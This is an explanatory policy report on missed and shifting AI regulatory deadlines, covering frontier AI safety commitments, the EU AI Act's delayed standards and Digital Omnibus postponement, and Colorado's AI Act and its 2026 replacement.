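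Whether Google broke the commitments depends on the clause. One clause required it to assess risks before deployment. Google says it did so, and nobody has produced evidence that it didn't. Even PauseAI's campaign briefing, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that clause. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Fortune asked in April whether government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer. It confirmed the British institute's role only in August, five months after the release. The promise had no deadline, so Google could say it complied, but an explanation of who checked a model is much less useful when the public has already been using it for months.

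Google was not unusually slow, as OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that Google first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

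### What publishing on time shows

Publishing a framework on time shows that a company can write a policy by a given day and wants people to know it has one. Eight signatories missed the deadline, so meeting it has some value as evidence, but it is weak evidence that a company would follow its policy when doing so became expensive. Google published its framework early but was late with its report seven weeks later.

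The frameworks were poor on the whole. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve against detailed criteria, and the median score was about 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The study also found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

A company that expects critics to check its work has good reason to be vague. The Midas Project could catch xAI only because xAI had published a number. A company that promises to keep risks "acceptable" can't be caught this way, yet it still meets a publication deadline. As long as companies write the content themselves, such deadlines will probably produce more documents but not stricter ones.

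Starting this way had some merit, because the companies knew most about their own systems in 2024 and governments could not have written good technical thresholds for them. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels have since built on the frameworks by requiring large developers to have one and follow it. Gallagher, who describes this history, thinks the laws have the same weakness as the frameworks, because they let companies decide what their frameworks say and check their own compliance. Gallagher would prefer a system closer to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a government regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that California's law prescribes so little, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards.

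The companies have also kept revising their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained thresholds and both kinds of halt. The institute does not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the retreat from these pledges as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

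## The EU AI Act's missed preparatory deadlines

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depended on work that other bodies had to finish first, whereas the Seoul companies could publish their frameworks without waiting for anyone else. Before the duties applied, a company needed guidelines to determine whether its system counted as high-risk, harmonised standards to know what would satisfy the law, and a designated national authority to supervise it. All three were late, as was the code of practice meant to do a similar job for general-purpose AI models.

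| Preparatory work | Who was responsible | Legal basis | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | Article 56 | 2 May 2025 | Delivered 10 July 2025 |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC | Article 40 and the Commission's request | April 2025, then 31 August 2025 | First standard took legal effect 14 October 2026 |
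| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | The Commission | Article 6(5) | 2 February 2026 | Draft published 19 May 2026 |
| National authorities | Member states | Article 70 | 2 August 2025 | 9 of 27 states had named both kinds by 17 June 2026 |

### The code of practice

Companies can choose whether to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The original plan was to finish four rounds of drafting by April 2025 and have a final text by 1 May, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A few days after the legal deadline, the AI Office told participants to expect the code "ahead of August 2025", as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported.

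The Commission received the final text 69 days late. Thirteen independent experts had written it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The law firm King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) attributed the delay to intense debate and lobbying. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also blamed disagreement over the contents.

The duties still began on 2 August 2025, so companies had 23 days to study the code instead of three months. The delay did limited harm because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

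Many companies and some governments had wanted a longer delay. Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, among others, signed a letter asking for a two-year delay and for no enforcement until practical standards and guidance were ready. The Czech Republic also wanted at least two years. On 4 July, before the code was published, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

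The code had an advantage over the other preparatory work because the Commission could write common rules itself if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 (*Article 56* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Anyone who disliked the draft code therefore had some reason to accept it, since they might like the Commission's rules even less. It is unclear how much this influenced the drafters, but they did finish before that date.

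### The harmonised standards

The harmonised standards were delayed much longer. These standards are meant to turn the Act's broad legal requirements into technical instructions. For example, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a standard should offer methods for providing that oversight and criteria for checking that it works.

The Commission starts the process by sending a request to the European standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, which may refuse it. If they accept, a committee drafts the text. For AI this is JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the drafts. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, where national members and others can comment, and then normally to a formal vote before publication.

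A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which must show that a system it doubts breaks the law.

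The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee therefore began work from a legislative proposal that was still changing. The committee had to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

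The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, when the first deadline had already passed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explains that the subject was "technically complex and novel" and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. This was never realistic. A presentation on JTC 21 in a document from the Council of the EU dates the first drafts mature enough for public comment to the last quarter of 2025 and projects delivery in the second half of 2026. (The presentation gives the new deadline as August 2026, which the committee also missed.)

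Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new standard. This was defensible, since a company could otherwise have been presumed to comply with the law by following a text written for another purpose. However, it gave the drafters a lot of extra work on an already tight schedule.

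In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the development of standards. It allowed them to skip the formal vote on a draft that did well in the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee would then save any comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a draft could be published with a flaw that a commenter had correctly identified.

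The first standard, EN 18286, seems to have gone through a vote anyway. A catalogue entry from iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. On 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were originally due to begin, no company could have claimed a presumption of conformity from any harmonised standard under the Act.

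EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". Companies are still waiting for the other standards, which cover most of what the Act requires of the AI system itself. These were in development as of October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act*.

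The process has drawn complaints about transparency as well as speed. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, pressed the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. An earlier Ombudsman document describes a complainant's questions about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

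### The guidelines on high-risk systems

The Commission can blame outside bodies for the late standards, but it was itself responsible for the guidelines. Article 6(5), quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*, required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk duties were due to apply, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

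Officials said they needed more time to take account of stakeholder feedback. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* describes this as the Commission's second missed deadline for the guidelines. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, 106 days late, and took comments until 23 June. It does not appear to have published a final version.

By February the Commission had proposed postponing the duties that the guidelines were supposed to explain, which is unlikely to have made the work more urgent. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* pointed out that the draft gave the later dates. The law that changed the dates did not take effect until July.

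Late guidelines may cause more trouble than late standards for a company unsure whether its system is high-risk. A company that knows its system is high-risk can at least begin work on risk management and documentation, but an unsure one might spend heavily on duties it does not have, or wrongly assume it has none. Even finished guidelines would not settle every case, because they are not binding. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

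### The national authorities

Article 70 required each member state to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025 and notify the Commission. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems and enforces the rules. A notifying authority approves and oversees the notified bodies, the independent organisations that inspect certain systems before they go on sale.

A week before the deadline to appoint national AI regulators, most EU states were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Germany and Portugal both missed the deadline. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that German consumer groups and regulators were urging the government to act. ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025) reported that the Commission had also postponed its promised public list of the national authorities.

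The member states gave no common reason. Germany chose to name its authorities through a new law, which meant consulting its federal states and industry associations first. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes a draft that makes the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor but leaves some sectors, such as finance, to their existing regulators. Dividing powers this way takes negotiation, but naming an authority does not pose a new technical problem, as writing a standard for AI robustness does.

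More than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute counted only nine states with both authorities in place. Twelve had made some progress, such as proposing a law or naming one of the two, and six had named neither.

This delay weakened rules already in force, including the Act's bans and penalty provisions. In a state without a market surveillance authority, it was unclear who would investigate a breach.

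### Whether companies could comply without standards

Most high-risk systems can comply with the Act without the missing standards, although some supporters of a delay treated this as impossible. Their complaint that the standards were missing was fair.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company without one can decide how to meet the Act's requirements, test its system and document the results. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight sensitive areas that the Act lists do the conformity assessment themselves, through internal control, with no outside inspector (a "notified body"). Recruitment software falls into this group, so its developer could finish the assessment without a standard, though an authority would be more likely to disagree with its methods later.

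Biometric systems, the remaining area, are a harder case. If no standard exists, the provider generally has to use a notified body designated under the Act. The late standards therefore left providers needing these bodies, but the authorities responsible for approving them were also late and might not yet have done so. A provider may choose a notified body in any member state, which helps. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority has to act as the notified body, and some states had not named one. Providers of these systems could have been unable to comply for a time, through no fault of their own.

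The rules for general-purpose models are a useful comparison because they had applied for more than a year by October 2026, even though the Commission had not requested standards for them. Providers rely on the code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The comparison is imperfect because relatively few companies build such models, and many of those are large. High-risk systems also come from small firms that can't easily pay lawyers to interpret a vague requirement.

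Cost is the better argument for postponing the duties. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, for *European AI Standards* and called harmonised standards the cornerstone of "efficient" compliance. The European Union also relied mainly on cost to justify the postponement. In the preamble to the Omnibus, it warned of a significant increase in implementation costs and of problems that would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the rules, but it did not describe compliance as impossible.

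Under *Article 41* of the AI Act, the Commission may also fill the gap with common specifications, its own technical rules, if the standards bodies miss their deadline and it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. A system that follows these rules gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standards. Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering this option, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*.

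The Commission had reasons for caution. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial copy of the Act, it should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay before turning to common specifications. Writing them would also have taken time, and the Commission would have had to repeal them as the standards arrived. Still, the second missed deadline fell nearly a year before the duties were originally due to start. Even rough specifications for a few of the ten areas would have made it harder to argue for postponing all of the duties.

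### No penalty for being late

A company that breaks the Act can be fined, but the Act set no penalty for the bodies that missed these four deadlines. If the code or the standards were late, the Commission could step in but did not have to. If the Commission's own guidelines were late, nothing followed automatically. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to carry out EU law, but this general remedy is slow and does not put an authority in place by the deadline.

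The Commission had little leverage over CEN and CENELEC, since it needed them to accept its request. In the 2025 decision, it asked them for progress reports every three months and evidence of their best efforts. It also asked them to tell it promptly if they needed more time, so that it could take "appropriate action", which might include changing the deadline again.

Industry experts help write the standards, and some companies stood to gain if the duties started later, though this doesn't mean that anyone slowed the work on purpose. The people doing the preparation lost little by being late, and their delay became the main official reason for postponing the duties. The EU's lawmakers responded in the preamble to the Omnibus by asking the Commission to have the missing support ready "in due time".

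## The Digital Omnibus and the postponed EU rules for high-risk AI

European companies were asking for a postponement more than a year before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The postponement came six days before that date, in a law that also changed many other parts of the AI Act.

### The clock-stop letter

On 3 July 2025, European executives published an open letter asking Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and three of her colleagues for a two-year delay. SpaceDaily counted 46 signatories, but the copy on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, lists 58, including the heads of ASML and Mercedes-Benz.

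The executives' "clock-stop" would have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, then a month away, and those for high-risk systems, then thirteen months away. They wanted time for the guidelines and standards to be finished, and also for "further simplification of the new rules". They were therefore asking for lighter duties as well as a delay, though the late standards were a reason only for the delay.

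The idea had a recent precedent. Earlier in 2025, the EU had passed a "stop-the-clock" law that postponed some companies' duties on sustainability reporting and due diligence, leaving changes to the duties themselves for separate negotiations. Such a law can pass quickly because legislators have to agree only on the dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that proposals drafted by the Polish government raised the possibility of doing the same for the AI Act.

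### From "no pause" to a proposal

The Commission said in June that it was open to pausing the AI Act if the tools for compliance weren't ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), but it ruled out a pause on 4 July.

The general-purpose duties began on schedule, four weeks after the refusal. On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after the refusal, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties.

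By then the standards and many national authorities were late, so the Commission could say that the condition it had set in June was met. But the delay was easy to foresee in July, when the standards were already well behind schedule. It would have been more accurate to tell the executives that the general-purpose duties would start on time but the high-risk date was in doubt.

The Commission had consulted widely by then, though mostly about its digital rules in general. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring, 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the whole package would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which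 it normally compares the options for a major law. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no options it could meaningfully compare.

The Commission also departed from the sustainability precedent by putting the new dates in the same proposal as changes to staff training, registration, the use of sensitive personal data and the powers of its AI Office. A dispute about any of these changes could hold up the postponement.

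### Duties that would wait for the standards

Under the Commission's conditional proposal, the start of the duties depended on when the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would have begun 6 months after that decision for listed uses, such as recruitment, and 12 months after it for regulated products, but no later than the long-stop dates. The table shows how this would have worked for different decision dates.

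| Date of the Commission's decision | Start for listed uses | Start for regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (long-stop date) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop date) |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 (long-stop date) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop date) |

If the decision had come on 1 September 2027, the six-month period would have ended on 1 March 2028, but the rules for the listed uses would have applied three months earlier, on the long-stop date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the rules applied to the listed uses, and one after 2 August 2027 would not have changed when they applied to products.

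This design is attractive because it ties when the duty starts to the reason for the delay. If companies can't reasonably comply without standards, the delay should last only until the standards are ready. The long-stop dates guard against the risk that the standards never arrive.

The weak point was the decision to start the duties. The Commission suggested that adequate measures might include harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines, but it set no minimum, so it could have started the duties with only a few standards in place or waited for nearly all of them. It would also have been judging its own work, since its guidelines were among the late measures.

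### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reports that several member states had reservations about letting the Commission trigger the duties early, because this would create uncertainty. A company would have known the latest possible start date but might have had only six months' notice of an earlier one.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) shared this concern. On 18 March 2026, two committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Their aim was "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Arba Kokalari, one of the two MEPs who steered the proposal through Parliament, said companies needed clarity on whether their systems were high-risk.

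The legislators made the Commission's long-stop dates the fixed dates in the final law. This gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed and removed any chance of the rules applying earlier.

This certainty probably delays the duties for listed uses by a few months. If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the duties would have begun three months sooner than they now will. A decision on the day the law took effect would in theory have started them in January 2027, about ten months sooner, but that was never likely because no harmonised standard had legal effect yet.

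If the standards are very late, the two designs give the same result, because the duties begin on the same day whether or not the standards exist. Fixed dates still have the advantage that nobody can gain time by persuading the Commission to withhold its decision or by working slowly on a draft. A company that wants a further delay has to persuade the legislators to pass another law.

### Passing the delay in time

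Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* described "intense pressure" to finish before 2 August 2026, when companies' original duties would have begun. Legislators met that deadline.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its position |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
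| April 2026 | Negotiators fail to agree |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the deal |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law |
| 27 July 2026 | The law takes effect |

The whole process took 250 days. The AI Act itself had taken more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

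Governments worried about timing throughout. When Spain proposed adding to the list of prohibited AI practices, Belgium supported the aim but wrote in comments to the Council of the EU that the addition should not delay the Omnibus. On 10 April, industry associations called for "a swift agreement with simplification at its core" in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The talks failed later that month, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 17 April, the Council said an early agreement mattered because the application date was approaching.

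This default gave some leverage to anyone unenthusiastic about the delay, which may help explain why the final law includes protections the Commission had not proposed. Michael McNamara, the other MEP in charge of the proposal, welcomed the March compromise partly because it included a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

Even so, few legislators voted against the delay. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support therefore fell from 89 to 65 percent of the recorded votes. Both texts set the same dates for high-risk systems, so the drop was probably a reaction to something else in the deal. Most of the MEPs who withdrew their support abstained rather than voting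 against the law.

An EU law normally takes effect twenty days after publication, which in this case would have been 13 August, eleven days after the original duties were due to begin. The legislators shortened the wait to three days "as a matter of urgency", which left a margin of six days. Until late July, a cautious company had to prepare for duties that almost everyone expected to be postponed.

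### Systems already on the market

The postponement will have effects even after it ends, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the start date.

Suppose a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in October 2026. Under the original dates, the program would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. Under the Omnibus, it will already be on the market when the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027, so the company can keep selling it without meeting them, even to new customers, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A rival that launches a similar program in January 2028 must comply in full.

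According to the preamble, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual units. If the developer lawfully put one unit on the market or into use before the start date, later units of the same design are also exempt and need no additional certification.

The Omnibus thus gave companies 16 extra months to prepare recruitment software and other listed systems, and it exempted any such system they launched during those months. The effect was larger for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the duties for these products by one year but moved the exemption cut-off by two years, because the original Act had used 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for both groups.

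The exemption has limits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 however old they are, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The Act's bans and data protection law apply to old and new systems alike. Many AI products also change so often that they will lose the exemption fairly soon.

How soon a system loses the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change, which developers and authorities will probably dispute. The exemption will last longest for stable systems that nobody has a strong commercial reason to improve, such as a loan-scoring model that already works well enough for a bank. Loan applicants may care more about the model's errors than the bank does. The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid redesigns that would make a system fairer or safer, since a redesign could trigger the full set of duties.

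Some exemption of this kind is reasonable, because developers could not easily have designed an old product around requirements that did not exist, and recalling every existing system would be very disruptive. That argument is much weaker for a system launched in 2027, whose developer will have known the requirements for three years. The legislators postponed both the duties and the cut-off for the exemption. They could have postponed only the duties, so that systems launched after the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 would have had to comply once the duties began.

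### What stayed and what else changed

Kokalari told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The pause applied to the high-risk duties, but the dates for most of the Act's other rules did not change.

| Rule | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
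| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same marking, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
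| Bans on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

In their letter of July 2025, the executives asked for a 24-month delay. They got 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for regulated products, and no delay for general-purpose models.

The Commission wanted to give providers of existing systems until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking rule. Parliament preferred 2 November 2026, and the final law gives them until 2 December 2026.

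The new bans are a useful comparison with the high-risk duties because the legislators did not wait for a harmonised standard before imposing them. A provider may not market a system that is meant to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Developers must decide for themselves what is adequate, taking into account the state of the art and ways users might get around the safeguards. The legislators gave them about four months after the law took effect to comply. The bans cover a much narrower problem than the high-risk duties, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the products in question. Still, the legislators evidently did not think a company needs a finished standard before it can obey a broadly worded technical rule.

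Besides giving companies more time, the Omnibus narrowed the group of systems that count as high-risk. An AI component that only assists users, saves time or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own sector's law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

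The legislators were stricter than the Commission on some points. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring registration for systems that fall in a listed area but that their developers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The legislators kept the requirement but simplified it. They also added detailed enforcement powers for the AI Office to the law, including inspections and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. These powers apply to AI systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

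One change addresses the shortage of inspectors by letting organisations that already inspect products such as medical devices also check the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. These organisations have until 28 January 2028 to apply for formal approval under the AI Act.

The new law also sets deadlines for the Commission's preparatory work. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which of the Act's requirements can be relaxed for products whose own sector's rules already give equal protection. In a statement for the minutes of the Council of the EU, the Commission welcomed the agreement but said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines for two of its tasks, including the one due on 2 August 2027. A company that makes AI-equipped medical devices could therefore be waiting for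 the Commission again a year before the company's duties begin.

### Whether the delay was justified

The best argument for the delay is still that complying without standards would have cost companies more, for reasons outside their control. A company that designed its own system for human oversight might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared. The EU's legislators also warned in the preamble that national authorities could interpret and apply the same requirement differently.

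McNamara defended the law on these grounds, describing it as "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". Kokalari instead emphasised cutting red tape and keeping technology companies in Europe. These are legitimate political aims, but they would support a delay even if every standard had been ready. The recital on the new dates gives late preparation as the reason for them, so a reader who looked only there would miss how much of the campaign was about making the Act lighter.

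The Commission's case was weakest on the delay's effects on the public. It estimated the savings for businesses and administrations to the nearest €100,000 but did not estimate the harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay. It expected no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights because its amendments changed neither which systems were regulated nor the requirements for them. This reasoning leaves out the delay itself. A person rejected by a biased recruitment system earlier in 2027 gets no benefit from a requirement that begins that December, and may get none afterwards if the system is exempt. The final law also changed which systems were regulated.

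There were other options to compare. One was to set fixed dates, which Parliament and the Council did within months, replacing the conditional mechanism. Another was to postpone only the duties that depend most on technical standards. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties together, including the duty of some organisations to assess how a system will affect people's rights before they use it. That assessment depends less on engineering standards, though the AI Office still had to supply a template for it.

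Another option was to keep the date and delay enforcement, as the Act had done for general-purpose models. Companies would have had a legal duty from August 2026 but no risk of a fine for another year or so. The rules would have covered new systems from the start, and the exemption for older ones would not have grown. Companies could fairly object that they would have been formally breaking the law while they waited for the standards, and that customers or investors might have held this against them. An impact assessment could have weighed this objection against the drawbacks of a full postponement.

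The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared on time, because they paid for compliance work before they needed to, while competitors that had waited could put it off for another 16 months. Companies will remember this when the next deadline approaches. If the standards are late again, the duties for listed uses will still begin on 2 December 2027 unless the EU postpones them again. Supporters of another delay can now cite two precedents.

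## Colorado's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order

Colorado postponed its rules for high-risk AI in August 2025, before the EU postponed its own, and replaced them with lighter ones in May 2026. President Biden's executive order on AI set dozens of deadlines for federal agencies. Agencies seem to have met most of these, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

### Colorado's original law

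Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024, four weeks after its introduction. The Act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about people, such as hiring. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies that developed or used these systems would have to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, starting on 1 February 2026.

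A company that followed the Act's specific provisions would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. An employer using software to rank job applicants, for example, would need a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly check for discrimination. It would also have to tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data and let rejected applicants appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act.

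Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 with reservations. He objected that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone meant to discriminate, and he asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. His request made the effective date less credible from the start, because a company deciding in 2024 whether to pay for compliance work had good reason to wait for the revision.

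### A new date in August 2025

Legislators tried and failed to revise the Act in the spring of 2025, then tried again in a special session that August. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, Senate Bill 25B-004 as introduced would have replaced the 2024 provisions with rules for "algorithmic decision systems". Legislators could agree only on a new date, and the final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), replaced "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026". The bill kept its original title, which describes measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems".

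Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) shows that the Senate passed the bill on 25 August, the House passed it the next day, and Polis signed it on 28 August. The duties had been due to begin five months later.

The new date fell a few weeks after the end of the 2026 regular session. The delay gave companies five more months to prepare, but it probably helped legislators most, because it gave them another chance to agree on a replacement for the act.

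### The replacement of May 2026

According to Digital Policy Alert, Senate Bill 26-189 was introduced on 1 May 2026 and passed on 12 May. Governor Polis signed it two days later, 47 days before the original AI Act's duties were due to begin. The table compares the two laws.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users of high-risk systems | No new duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
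| Checking the system | Risk management programme, impact assessment, yearly review | None; companies keep records for three years |
| Telling people | Notice that a system is involved in the decision | Notice, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Challenging a decision | Correction of data; appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Correction of data; human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
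| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Application date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under the new law, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants must explain a rejection but does not have to check beforehand whether the software discriminates. A rejected applicant may learn more than under the old Act, but the public will learn less about whether the software treats groups of applicants differently.

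The legislators did strengthen the rules on liability. If a system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide the fault between its developer and the company using it, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. This may give developers a reason to test their products even though the law no longer requires them to.

Enforcement looks modest. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) usually requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, though this requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

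The new law also repeats a mistake from the EU's timetable. Companies must start giving explanations on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for adopting rules on what the explanations should contain. If the rules arrive that day, companies will have no time to study them.

The law's effective-date clause is also odd because it delays almost the whole text until 1 January 2027, apparently including the repeal of the 2024 Act. Read literally, this would leave the 2024 duties in force for the second half of 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) nevertheless concludes that the 2024 Act will not take effect. The discrepancy probably matters little unless the attorney general tries to enforce the 2024 duties during those months.

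### Federal pressure on Colorado

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws for a litigation task force at the Justice Department. It also required the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on how consumer protection law applies to AI and when federal rules could take precedence over a state's. Both were due on 11 March 2026. According to AESOP Academy (2026), summarising a report by Axios, both were still missing on 24 April. Colorado's legislators took up the replacement bill a week later.

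The Act also faced a lawsuit from xAI that was still pending when Polis signed the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the new date as well.

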